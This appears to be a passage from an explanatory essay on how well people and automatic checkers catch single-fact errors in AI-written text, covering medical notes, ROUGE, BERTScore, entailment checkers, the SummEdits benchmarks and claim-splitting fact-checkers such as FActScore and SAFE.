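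|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Second doctor | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5, original instructions | 66.9% | |
| GPT-5, improved instructions | 78.5% | |
| Doubao, several copies | 77.0% | 71.6% |

The models had some advantages. Myles and colleagues used 2,189 practice notes with known errors to improve GPT-5's instructions, and these came from the same exam questions as most of the test. GPT-5 scored 81.6% on the exam notes, level with the better doctor. On the hospital notes, where it had no practice set, it scored 72.9%, and the doctors scored 76% and 77%. But much stronger models have come out since GPT-5. I would be surprised if the best models of late 2026 didn't match both doctors, but these studies don't include them.

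Models with similar accuracy scores can also make very different mistakes. When Ahmed and colleagues showed the models ten solved examples resembling each note, GPT-5 scored 74.1% for detection and the older GPT-4.1 scored 72.9%. GPT-5 caught about 95% of the errors and GPT-4.1 only 67%, but GPT-5 also flagged many more correct notes, which kept its accuracy down. The scores imply that it flagged about 48% of them, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1. The better doctor flagged about the same share of correct notes as GPT-4.1 and caught 81% of the errors, so on this evidence that doctor was better at telling wrong notes from correct ones.

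### References that reviewers let through

Peer reviewers are experts too, but they check many things at once, and few look up every reference. In January 2026, GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding at least 100 fabricated citations in about 50 papers that had each been read by several reviewers and accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

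Some of the fabricated citations were entirely invented. Others cited a real paper but changed a detail, for example by adding an author or guessing a first name from an initial. These altered citations are close to single-fact errors. A reviewer who knows the real paper may well recognise it and miss the changed detail, just as people who know the story of Noah can miss the error when a question about the ark names Moses instead.

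GPTZero's count shows that several expert readers can all miss an error that any of them could have found with a quick search. The affected papers were only about 1% of those accepted, however. The count also doesn't measure what share of fabricated citations the reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many they caught in papers that the conference rejected or the authors corrected.

### Where review works

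The best evidence in favour of human review comes from an older technology, speech recognition. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 medical notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with the note at every stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, including indirectly, such as through a billing mistake.

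| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists' edits reduced the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, and the doctors' review reduced it to 21. It isn't surprising that the doctors removed a smaller share, because a professional had already missed the errors that reached them.

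The doctors missed some kinds of errors more often than others. Substitutions that made no sense fell from 31 to 12 between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, but wrong numbers fell only from 12 to 10. Errors in medication names and doses fell from 15 to 6, while all 15 errors in physical examination findings and all three in laboratory results remained. The counts are small, but they fit the general pattern that readers catch nonsense more easily than a plausible wrong detail. In one error that survived every stage, a doctor had dictated that a patient should take oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain, and the signed note left out "as needed".

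Speech recognition errors are probably easier to catch than a language model's. For instance, the software wrote "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial", which is obviously wrong. The doctors had also dictated the notes themselves, so they knew what the text should say. But even with an accurate transcript to compare against, the study's two annotators each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found, though most of the missed errors were minor.

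Newer systems listen to a whole consultation and use a language model to write the note. In *For the record*, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI tools for clinical records. They cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a real difference, but also found that serious errors persist in simulations of the newer systems. They report hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, or about one sentence in 68. At that rate a reader can go through several short notes without finding an error, and people tend to stop noticing errors after a run like that. Omissions are more common, and O´Kane and colleagues suspect that they are harder to spot.

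People can also do well when they have just seen what the text describes. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), Zhu, Zhong and colleagues showed 27 people, mostly students, a picture for six seconds and then a one-sentence description by a small AI model. The sentence appeared one word at a time, and participants had to say whether it matched the picture. Half of the 120 sentences contained a natural error, such as a wrong object or count.

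Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They recognised 91% of the wrong relations, 89% of the wrong entities and 86% of the wrong attributes (a category that includes counts), though the differences between these rates could easily be due to chance. The overall figure of 84% implies that they also rejected roughly a fifth of the correct sentences. They caught a much larger share of errors than participants in the studies of doctors' messages or chatbot answers, but their task was far easier because they knew they had to check, the sentence was short, and the evidence was fresh in their minds.

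Zhu and colleagues also recorded the participants' electrical brain activity. When people caught an error, the wrong word produced a stronger response than a correct word within about a tenth of a second, and again at about two tenths. When they missed the error, these early responses were weaker. Apparently, people often miss errors without first noticing them and talking themselves into accepting them. The recordings can't show why. The wrong word may have seemed to fit, or the person's attention may have wandered.

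### Help for the reader

Highlighting can show readers where to look for errors, unlike a general warning such as the one in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people compare products using either a search engine or a language model. When the model's information was right, its users chose about as well as search engine users and finished faster. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. In a second experiment, some users saw colour-coded highlights on information in which the model had low confidence. These users spotted the wrong information much more often than those without highlights and made better decisions.

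That result depends on the highlights being in the right place. A model can assign high probability to a wrong name, which then isn't highlighted, and a reader may assume that a passage without highlights has already been checked. If too many correct details are highlighted, people learn to ignore the highlights.

Written criticism can explain what is wrong as well as where. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, including flaws that other people had deliberately added to mislead readers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People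 working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. So people can filter out some of a model's false alarms, at least in code, where they can work through the program to check whether a bug is real.

Filtering gets harder when errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 medical notes contain an error and that GPT-5 performs as it did for Ahmed and colleagues. It would flag about 47 of the faulty notes and 456 correct ones, so more than nine out of ten flags would be false alarms. GPT-4.1 would flag about 34 faulty notes and 200 correct ones. A doctor who carefully checked every flag would still catch more errors with GPT-5, but would have to reread half of all the notes, and few doctors would keep that up for long.

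An assistant can also talk people out of a correct judgement. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people decide whether claims were true. Some could read passages from a search system, and others read a language model's verdict with an explanation. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those with explanations were faster, but they tended to believe the explanation even when it was wrong.

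Si and colleagues tried to reduce people's reliance on wrong explanations by having the model argue both for and against each claim. People did rely on them less, but they did no better overall than people who had only the passages found by search. Showing the passages and the explanation together didn't help either. For someone checking a name or a date, a passage from a reliable source therefore seems safer to rely on than a model's explanation, even if it takes longer to read.

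## Comparing a text with its source

Checking is simplest when nobody has to search for the right passage. If a model has summarised a report, the report itself settles every name and number in the summary. The checker doesn't need to know who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. It only has to notice that the summary has "Othmar Ammann" where the report has "Leon Moisseiff". (Strictly speaking, this finds unfaithful statements, and they are also factual errors only if the report is right.)

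The oldest automatic methods for comparing a text with its source are barely affected by a single wrong word, and the trained checkers that followed them often miss it too.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, became the standard way to score computer-written summaries. It compares a summary with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote, by counting n-grams, which are runs of n words in a row:

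ROUGE-n = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the summary) / (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The formula gives a kind of recall. Dividing by the number of n-grams in the summary instead gives precision, which makes more sense when the reference is a whole article, because a good summary leaves out most of the article.

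The correct paragraph about the bridge has 87 words, if "25-foot" counts as two, and 86 pairs of neighbouring words. With that paragraph as the reference, the four altered versions score as follows:

| Altered detail | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number (256,748 vehicles) | 86/87 = 98.9% | 84/86 = 97.7% |
| Name (Othmar Ammann) | 85/87 = 97.7% | 83/86 = 96.5% |
| Place (Vashon Island) | 84/87 = 96.6% | 82/86 = 95.3% |
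| Relation (trusses replaced girders) | 87/87 = 100% | 78/86 = 90.7% |

The version with trusses and girders swapped gets full marks on ROUGE-1, because it contains exactly the same words in a different order.

High scores for wrong text would do no harm if correct text always scored higher still, but it often doesn't. Take only the sentence about the designer, and compare a true rewording with a false copy:

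- "Its superstructure, with a 2,800-foot main span, was the work of the New York engineer Leon Moisseiff" scores 81% on ROUGE-1 and 47% on ROUGE-2.
- "Othmar Ammann, a New York engineer, designed its superstructure, with a main span of 2,800 feet" scores 88% and 87%.

No ROUGE pass mark can accept the true sentence and reject the false one. ROUGE mostly measures how closely a text's wording matches the reference, and a text with one substitution still matches very closely.

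### Comparing vectors instead of words

In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tried to fix a problem with word-matching measures, which can score an accurate rewording too low. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". Two older word-matching measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

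BERTScore relies on BERT, an early language model that turns each word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The calculation has three steps:

1. BERT produces a vector for each word of the reference (x₁ to xₘ) and each word of the text under test (y₁ to yₙ). A vector also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors in sentences about rivers and about money.
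2. The program pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text.
3. It averages these similarities in both directions:

Recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The final score is the F1 of the two. "Imported" can now match "foreign", but for the same reason "Ammann" can match "Moisseiff". BERT's vectors come largely from training to predict missing words. Both names are plausible in a sentence about who designed an American suspension bridge in the 1930s, so training does little to keep their vectors far apart. The surrounding words, which are identical here, bring the vectors even closer together. Zhang and colleagues didn't test names of this kind, so this is an inference from how the method works, but it closely resembles the partial matching that leads readers to accept Moses in place of Noah.

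Even a poor match between the names would barely lower the score in a text of this length. If the two words of Ammann's name matched Moisseiff's with a similarity of 0.8 (an invented figure) and the other 85 words matched perfectly, the score would be (85 + 2 × 0.8) / 87 = 0.995. With a similarity of 0 between the names, it would still be 0.977.

BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. A word that occurs in one of every 1,000 reference sentences gets a weight of 6.9, and a word that occurs in half of them gets 0.7. If both parts of the name had a weight of 6.9 and the other words averaged 3, the score would fall to 0.990, which is twice the drop without the weighting but still very small.

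Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore has difficulty with factual errors. They compared how people and BERTScore ranked 560 machine translations by similarity to a human reference translation, with 1st being the most similar. People ranked a translation that had "English" instead of "the German language" 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation had Hungary closing its border on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. People ranked it 413th, and BERTScore ranked it 135th. BERTScore also ranked an accurate translation too low. It put one that described a man as "about 1,80 metres in size" 551st, apparently because it failed to match this with the equivalent 5ft 11in.

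A wrong number can even raise a text's score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example in which changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%. The example comes from a search for changes that BERTScore fails to penalise, so it shows only that such cases exist.

### Asking whether the source implies the sentence

An entailment model is a more direct test. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers train these models on hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs written and labelled by paid workers. To check a summary, a program uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

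Early attempts did little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced much of the problem to length, because the models had learned from single sentences and then had to judge whole documents. In their main example, the last of a summary's three sentences had no support in the source. When the model read everything at once, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the source implied the summary. SummaC works through the texts sentence by sentence instead:

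1. It pairs every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source and gets an entailment probability for each pair.
2. For each summary sentence, it keeps only the highest probability, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best. In the example, this gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04.
3. It averages these values to get one score for the summary, here 0.67.

The second step clearly picks out the bad sentence, but the third step averages the scores, which hides much of this evidence. A summary with a score of 0.67 might contain one false sentence or three sentences with middling scores. A bad sentence also lowers the average less in a longer text. If the five correct sentences about the bridge scored 0.98 each and the one with Ammann scored 0.04, the average would be 0.82. In a text of 20 sentences with one such error, it would be 0.93.

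Taking the minimum avoids this, since the score would be 0.04 however long the text was. But the minimum also picks up every low score the model wrongly gives to a correct sentence. If the model made this mistake on one correct sentence in 20, and the mistakes were independent, it would reject 26% of correct texts with six sentences and 64% of those with 20. Laban and colleagues worried about such extreme values and built a second version of SummaC, which uses all the probabilities for a summary sentence and not only the highest. It still averages over the summary's sentences. To find a single wrong detail, it is better to show the reader the lowest-scoring sentences than to combine the scores.

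Checking sentence by sentence can still miss an error, because a sentence can contain many details. The sentence about the designer also gives the engineer's city and the length of the span, which may both be right when the name is wrong. A correct summary sentence can also combine details from two source sentences, so that neither fully supports it alone.

SummaC's second version nevertheless reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries, 5 points higher than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that a checker flags and the share of faithful ones that it accepts. Guessing gives 50% no matter how common errors are.

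### Shortcuts learned in training

An entailment model can get most of its training examples right without comparing meanings. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In MNLI, a widely used training collection, they found 2,158 examples where this shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it fails. In about half of those 261, the premise has "not" or a similar word and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model can get those right by learning to look for negation.

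To test this, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The shortcuts gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including one built on BERT, were nearly always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second. When the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", the BERT model got none right.

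The altered bridge sentence, which replaces girders with trusses, contains the same kind of error. A model that relies on shared words is likely to miss it. McCoy and colleagues found that models did better after training that included examples like those in the test, so the weakness isn't built into BERT and comes at least partly from what the usual training data leave out.

Evidence about numbers is more mixed. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) tested several checkers on summaries with errors inserted by simple rules, using 25 examples of each kind of error. SummaC caught every swapped number, date and name. DAE, an older checker that applies entailment to the grammatical links between words, caught 13 of the numbers, 3 of the dates and 11 of the names.

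SummaC's perfect result probably makes it look better than it is. Laban and colleagues suspected that the specialised checkers had adapted to the quirks of this simple test. One version of SummaC had learned its settings from errors made by the same rules. On harder errors in the same study, described below, its balanced accuracy fell from 96.8% to 58.8%.

### A small drop that only a comparison reveals

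*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested all these methods on single errors written by people. Paid workers made the smallest change to a news article's summary that would introduce one error, which produced 889 pairs of summaries. The checkers then compared each version with the article.

Ma and colleagues evaluated the checkers with two measures. The first is how often an altered summary scores lower than its original. The second, ROC AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen altered summary, which may be about a different article. Guessing gives 50% on both. The results below are for the 693 pairs in which the workers had to produce a particular type of error. QAFactEval, in the last row, generates questions about the summary and checks whether the answers found in the article match those in the summary.

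| Checker | Altered version scores below its own original | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 53.2% |
| BERTScore | 81.4% | 55.0% |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |

BERTScore gives the altered summary a lower score than the correct one about four times out of five. But the drop is small compared with the differences in score between correct summaries, which depend on things like how closely each follows the article's wording. Someone who has just received a summary from a model has no correct version to compare it with, and BERTScore is then barely better than chance at detecting an error.

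Nearly every checker did worse on errors that reused words from the article. One article mentioned drugs worth more than $105 million and a separate seizure of nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine, and a worker changed the value in the summary to $250 million. A program that looks for words or numbers missing from the article would not catch this error, because "250" and "million" both appear there. ROUGE-2 scored the altered version lower in 78% of pairs when the error introduced something new, but in only 57% when the error came from the article.

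Plausibility also mattered, at least in some examples. A summary about a couple who live in 1960s style mentioned Claire Nugent and an old record player. When a worker replaced Nugent with "Tim Horton", 11 of the 12 checkers in the study gave the altered version a lower score. When another worker changed the record player to a black and white TV, which suits the decade equally well, only four checkers scored it lower.

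### SummEdits and the arrival of large language models

By 2023 people could simply give a chatbot the source and the summary and ask whether they agreed. Laban and colleagues built a benchmark called SummEdits to measure how well this works. They made it in three steps:

1. A person checked a summary against its document and discarded it if it had any flaw.
2. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote many slightly edited versions. Some edits changed the meaning and others only the wording.
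3. The same person labelled each version as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline, and the researchers dropped the borderline cases.

The person had already read the document, so they could judge each edit quickly, and different people nearly always agreed on the labels. The final benchmark has 6,348 summaries from ten fields, including news, US bills, Shakespeare's plays and sales calls. About 63% are inconsistent with their source. For example, a correct summary of a scene in *Coriolanus* says Cominius warns that Marcius's alliance with the Volscians will endanger Rome. The edited version says that an alliance with the Romans will endanger the Volscians.

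GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people. GPT-3.5 scored 71.3%, QAFactEval 65.7% and SummaC 58.8%. Most of the other language models did worse than QAFactEval, a much smaller specialised program.

The gap between GPT-4 and people is smaller than it looks, because the people had already checked the unedited summary and could concentrate on what had changed. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4 the unedited summary as well, its score rose to 88.9%. It could usually judge whether a change mattered once it could see the change. It did worse when it had to compare every detail of a summary with a long document, which is what a user needs it to do.

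The results also varied with the kind of change:

| Inconsistent summaries | Average of 13 checkers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Name or phrase changed | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 62.9% | 81.3% |
| Unsupported fact added | 64.1% | 87.0% |
| Negation added | 69.7% | 92.7% |
| One kind of change only | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| All four kinds of change | 74.1% | 94.3% |

Changed names and words swapped for their opposites were the hardest to detect. Both replace a word with another of the same type, whereas an added "not" or an additional fact gives a checker something extra to notice. The differences may be larger than the table suggests, because many summaries contained several kinds of change and count in more than one row. Laban and colleagues also used GPT-4 to sort the changes, and it made some mistakes.

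The last two rows matter most for single-fact errors. A checker that only has to decide whether a summary contains an error has more chances to find one when there are several, so its score on summaries with many errors overstates how well it does on a summary with one.

### One replaced phrase at a time

In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) allowed only one change per summary. A language model picks out an exact phrase, supplies a replacement and explains why the result is wrong. A program then makes the substitution and leaves the rest of the summary unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus produced 2,121 inconsistent summaries this way, and the researchers added 2,120 consistent ones from SummEdits.

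The instructions, however, ruled out the plainest errors: swapping one name, number, date or sum of money for another, using an opposite, or adding a negation. GPT-4 Turbo then filtered out any changed dates, numbers and opposites that the models had produced anyway. Of the four bridge errors, only the swapped relation would clearly have been allowed. The benchmark mostly tests subtler problems, such as a slight shift in meaning or a conclusion that the document doesn't support.

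The models of 2023 missed a fair number of simple swaps, although Thorat and colleagues considered such swaps too easy. In Laban and colleagues' test, which used errors generated by rules, GPT-4 caught an average of 77% of the swapped names and 84% of the swapped numbers across different instructions.

The false positive rates in the table are calculated from accuracy and recall, given that almost exactly half of the summaries are inconsistent. The last column gives the score for both flagging an inconsistent summary and explaining the error, with half marks for a partly correct explanation.

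| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Flagged and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 53.7% | 6% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 72.5% | 26% | 45.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.0% | 67.0% | 25% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.0% | 43.1% | 5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.7% | 87.2% | 80% | 27.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o catches more errors and raises more false alarms. If one summary in 20 contained an error, about one in three of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with about one in eight of GPT-4o's. Claude would miss nearly half of the errors, and GPT-4o just over a quarter. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest recall of the five only because it flags nearly everything.

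A correct flag was often of limited use to a reader. No model scored above 50% when it had to both flag an error and explain it correctly. Thorat and colleagues analysed 350 wrong or partly wrong explanations and found that 45% blamed an unrelated part of the text. A reader who relied on one of these might change a correct detail and leave the error in place.

Two small models trained to compare texts with their sources did worse than most of the general ones. MiniCheck judged 60.0% of the summaries correctly and AlignScore 57.4%. They need far less computing power, which matters when checking millions of summaries, but on these errors they are not much better than guessing.

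All these language models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do when given a source. GPT-4 already scored 11 points higher than GPT-3.5 in SummEdits. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash found fewer errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash (43% recall, compared with 56%), though it was better at explaining those it found.

### Swapped names in a test from 2026

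More recent evidence about trained comparison models comes from translation. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) studied programs that score a machine translation by comparing it with a human one. The best of these programs also read the original sentence. The researchers kept the machine translation fixed and planted errors in the human translation, for example by replacing the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso. The wrong name no longer matches the one in the machine translation, so the score should fall, or at least not rise.

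For the sentences with the fewest swapped names, the score still rose in 38% of cases with xCOMET-XXL and 30% with MetricX-24-XXL, two leading learned measures. For those with the most swapped names, it rose in 9% and 12% of cases. Reversed meanings, such as a drug that "did not improve" symptoms, raised the score in only 7% and 4% of cases. As in SummEdits, swapped names were harder to detect than negations, and a few errors were harder to detect than many.

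The older measures did so badly that the test itself looks doubtful. BERTScore rose in 98% of the sentences with the fewest swaps. Across all the swapped names, chrF, which counts shared strings of letters on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 43 points on average. A wrong name can't normally make one text overlap that much more with another. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered translations, and it probably changed more than the names, perhaps making the wording more like a machine's. It also wrote the translations with reversed meanings, but chrF fell by 5 points for those, as one would expect. If the versions with swapped names do differ in other ways, the figures of 38% and 30% are probably too high.

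REBEAL is also only indirect evidence about summaries, because the error is in the text the program compares against, not the text it judges. But Kim and colleagues also looked at errors that nobody had planted. In human translations, 87% of the passages where annotators had marked a wrong name contained exactly one.

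## Splitting a text into claims and looking each one up

Most AI-written answers come without a source to compare them with. If someone asks a chatbot about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, there may be no single document that settles every detail of the answer. A program can instead take the answer apart and look up the pieces:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge".
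3. Search an encyclopedia or the web for evidence about each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. A large language model usually does this, though an entailment model can too.
5. Combine the verdicts, usually into the share of claims that have support.

This method should suit single-fact errors because it puts a wrong name in a short claim of its own, rather than in a sentence with several correct details. But the error can get lost at any of the five steps.

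### FActScore and SAFE

The procedure goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into claims, and others with fact-checking experience looked the claims up in Wikipedia. The score of a biography is a simple fraction:

FActScore = (claims that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims in the text)

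A system's score is the average over all the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, with an average of 35 claims per biography. Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%, with an average of 41. Splitting sentences into claims mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the verdicts, depending on the system.

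Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. One language model splits the text into claims, a search program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model decides whether each claim is true. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores.

An overall score can be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. With a small Llama model as the judge, the automatic score for Perplexity was 71.6%, almost exactly the human figure, but the judge's F1 for finding unsupported claims was only 51%. Since it flagged about as many claims as people did, its precision and recall must both have been close to 51%, which means it missed about half of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about as many supported ones. ChatGPT judged individual claims better, with an F1 between 66% and 88%, and most of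 its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In 17%, ChatGPT reached the right verdict when given only the relevant passage, so the errors came from including the other passages.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google for each claim instead of relying on Wikipedia. It also rewrites claims that contain vague references and drops claims irrelevant to the question, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026).

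*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) independently compared SAFE and FActScore with three people who checked 786 claims from biographies using the whole internet. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of the claims and FActScore on 70.0%. FActScore did worse mainly because it tests whether Wikipedia supports a claim, and Wikipedia leaves out many true details. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response. The study's own checker, BAFE, agreed with the majority on 89.3% of the claims and was more than four times faster.

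### How well the newer versions work

Later checkers mostly try to split texts more sensibly or search less. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a search could verify. Such checkers can still take more than 100 seconds per response, so Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained one small model to extract and judge all the claims together. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores the evidence, so one search can serve several claims.

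In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a program that checks simple sentences whole and complicated ones detail by detail. It then searches again for any details that the first search left unresolved. They compared it with earlier checkers on three collections of long answers. Every checker used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as its judge, except VeriFastScore, which has its own model. FastFact, from 2025, runs fewer searches by relying heavily on what the model learned in training.

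| Checker | Sentences that got a verdict | Balanced accuracy on those sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FastFact | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| VeriScore | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| ElementCheck | 80.9% | 64.8% |

SAFE did little better than guessing here, and far worse than in the test with biographies. The small judge may partly explain this, but the measure matters too. In the largest of the three collections, the results imply that about four in five sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would give a plain accuracy of about 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

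Wang and colleagues also tested how much the search matters, using a simpler version of ElementCheck with the same judge:

| Evidence | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 search results | 16% | 5% |
| 20 search results | 11% | 3% |
| 5 passages from full web pages | 9% | 7% |
| 10 search results, then a second search for open details | 52% | 11% |

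Giving the judge more text at once made it miss more errors. A second search aimed at the details still unresolved more than tripled recall but also doubled the false positive rate.

The full program caught 56% of the unsupported sentences with GPT-4o-mini and 80% with the newer GPT-5.1, but the share of supported sentences it wrongly flagged also rose, from 13% to 33%. Its d′, the measure of sensitivity from the Moses experiments, was about 1.3 with both models. With GPT-5.1, the program flagged sentences more readily but was hardly any better at telling the two kinds apart.

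VeriScore let few errors through in a small audit by Amatya and colleagues. Two of them labelled 300 claims by small Llama models without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. However, these models made many errors. VeriScore found support for only about a third of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. A mostly invented biography is probably much easier to fault than a correct one with a single name changed.

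The audit also showed that the procedure is unstable. VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses when it processed them twice. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points.

Agreement with people is a less reliable measure of accuracy for more specialised texts. In *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked claims from long AI-written research reports. Working alone, they correctly judged only 60.8% of a set of claims with known answers. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds in which they settled disputes between the existing labels and a checker that had to submit evidence.

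### Where the bridge errors can get lost

The four altered paragraphs about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge show how each step can fail. The failures are invented, and a good checker would avoid many of them.

Splitting can remove the swapped relation. In the altered sentence, 25-foot trusses replace the solid 8-foot girders of an earlier plan. A model might split it into "The plans for the bridge included 25-foot trusses", "The plans for the bridge included solid 8-foot girders" and "The design of the bridge changed". All three are true because none mentions which design came first. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for veterinary answers, reports a manual check of 120 splits that found problems in 11, including five slight changes of meaning. The paper considers most of them minor, but a slight change is enough to lose an error that consists only of who did what.

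Rewriting a claim so that it can be checked on its own can replace the wrong engineer with the right one. Suppose the sentence about the designer is split into "Othmar Ammann was a New York engineer" and "He designed its superstructure". The second claim needs a name in place of "he". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises an earlier method in which the model fills such gaps from its own knowledge instead of from the text, because this can introduce errors. In this example it could also hide an error, because a model that knows the bridge's history might write "Leon Moisseiff designed the superstructure of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge". The evidence supports that claim, but the original text names Ammann.

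A claim with a vague reference is hard to look up. A search for "256,748 vehicles crossed in four months" is unlikely to find the right record, because the claim doesn't name the bridge. The claim-splitting test in *TriQua* (2026) therefore fails any claim with a vague reference that the original text could have clarified.

Even if the claim names the bridge, the search may not find the traffic table that contains the correct total. The checker would then mark the altered number as unsupported, but it would give the correct number, 265,748, the same verdict. By contrast, plenty of evidence seems to fit the claim that names the wrong engineer. A search for Ammann and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would probably find pages about the collapse, which name Moisseiff as the designer and Ammann as an investigator.

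The judge then has to work out which man did what. A model that mostly looks for matching topics may accept the claim because Ammann, the bridge and engineering all appear on the same page. It may also accept "The bridge carried a road from Tacoma to Vashon Island" when the passage confirms only the Tacoma end. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) categorizes verdicts that the evidence doesn't justify. One category is for evidence about the wrong person or thing, and another is for evidence about the right one but with a different relation, quantity or time.

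Judging whether a source supports a claim is difficult even when both are provided. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims paired with their sources. This is about level with the best published checker.

### One wrong claim in thirty

Suppose every step works and the checker rejects only the claim about Ammann. The bridge paragraph contains about 15 claims, so its score is 14/15, or 93.3%. In a longer answer with 30 claims, one error gives 29/30, or 96.7%. Both scores look excellent next to the 71.5% for Perplexity's biographies.

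The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Wang and colleagues found that SAFE split the same set of answers into an average of 94 claims each, and VeriScore into 34. At those averages, an answer with one rejected claim would score 98.9% with SAFE and 97.1% with VeriScore.

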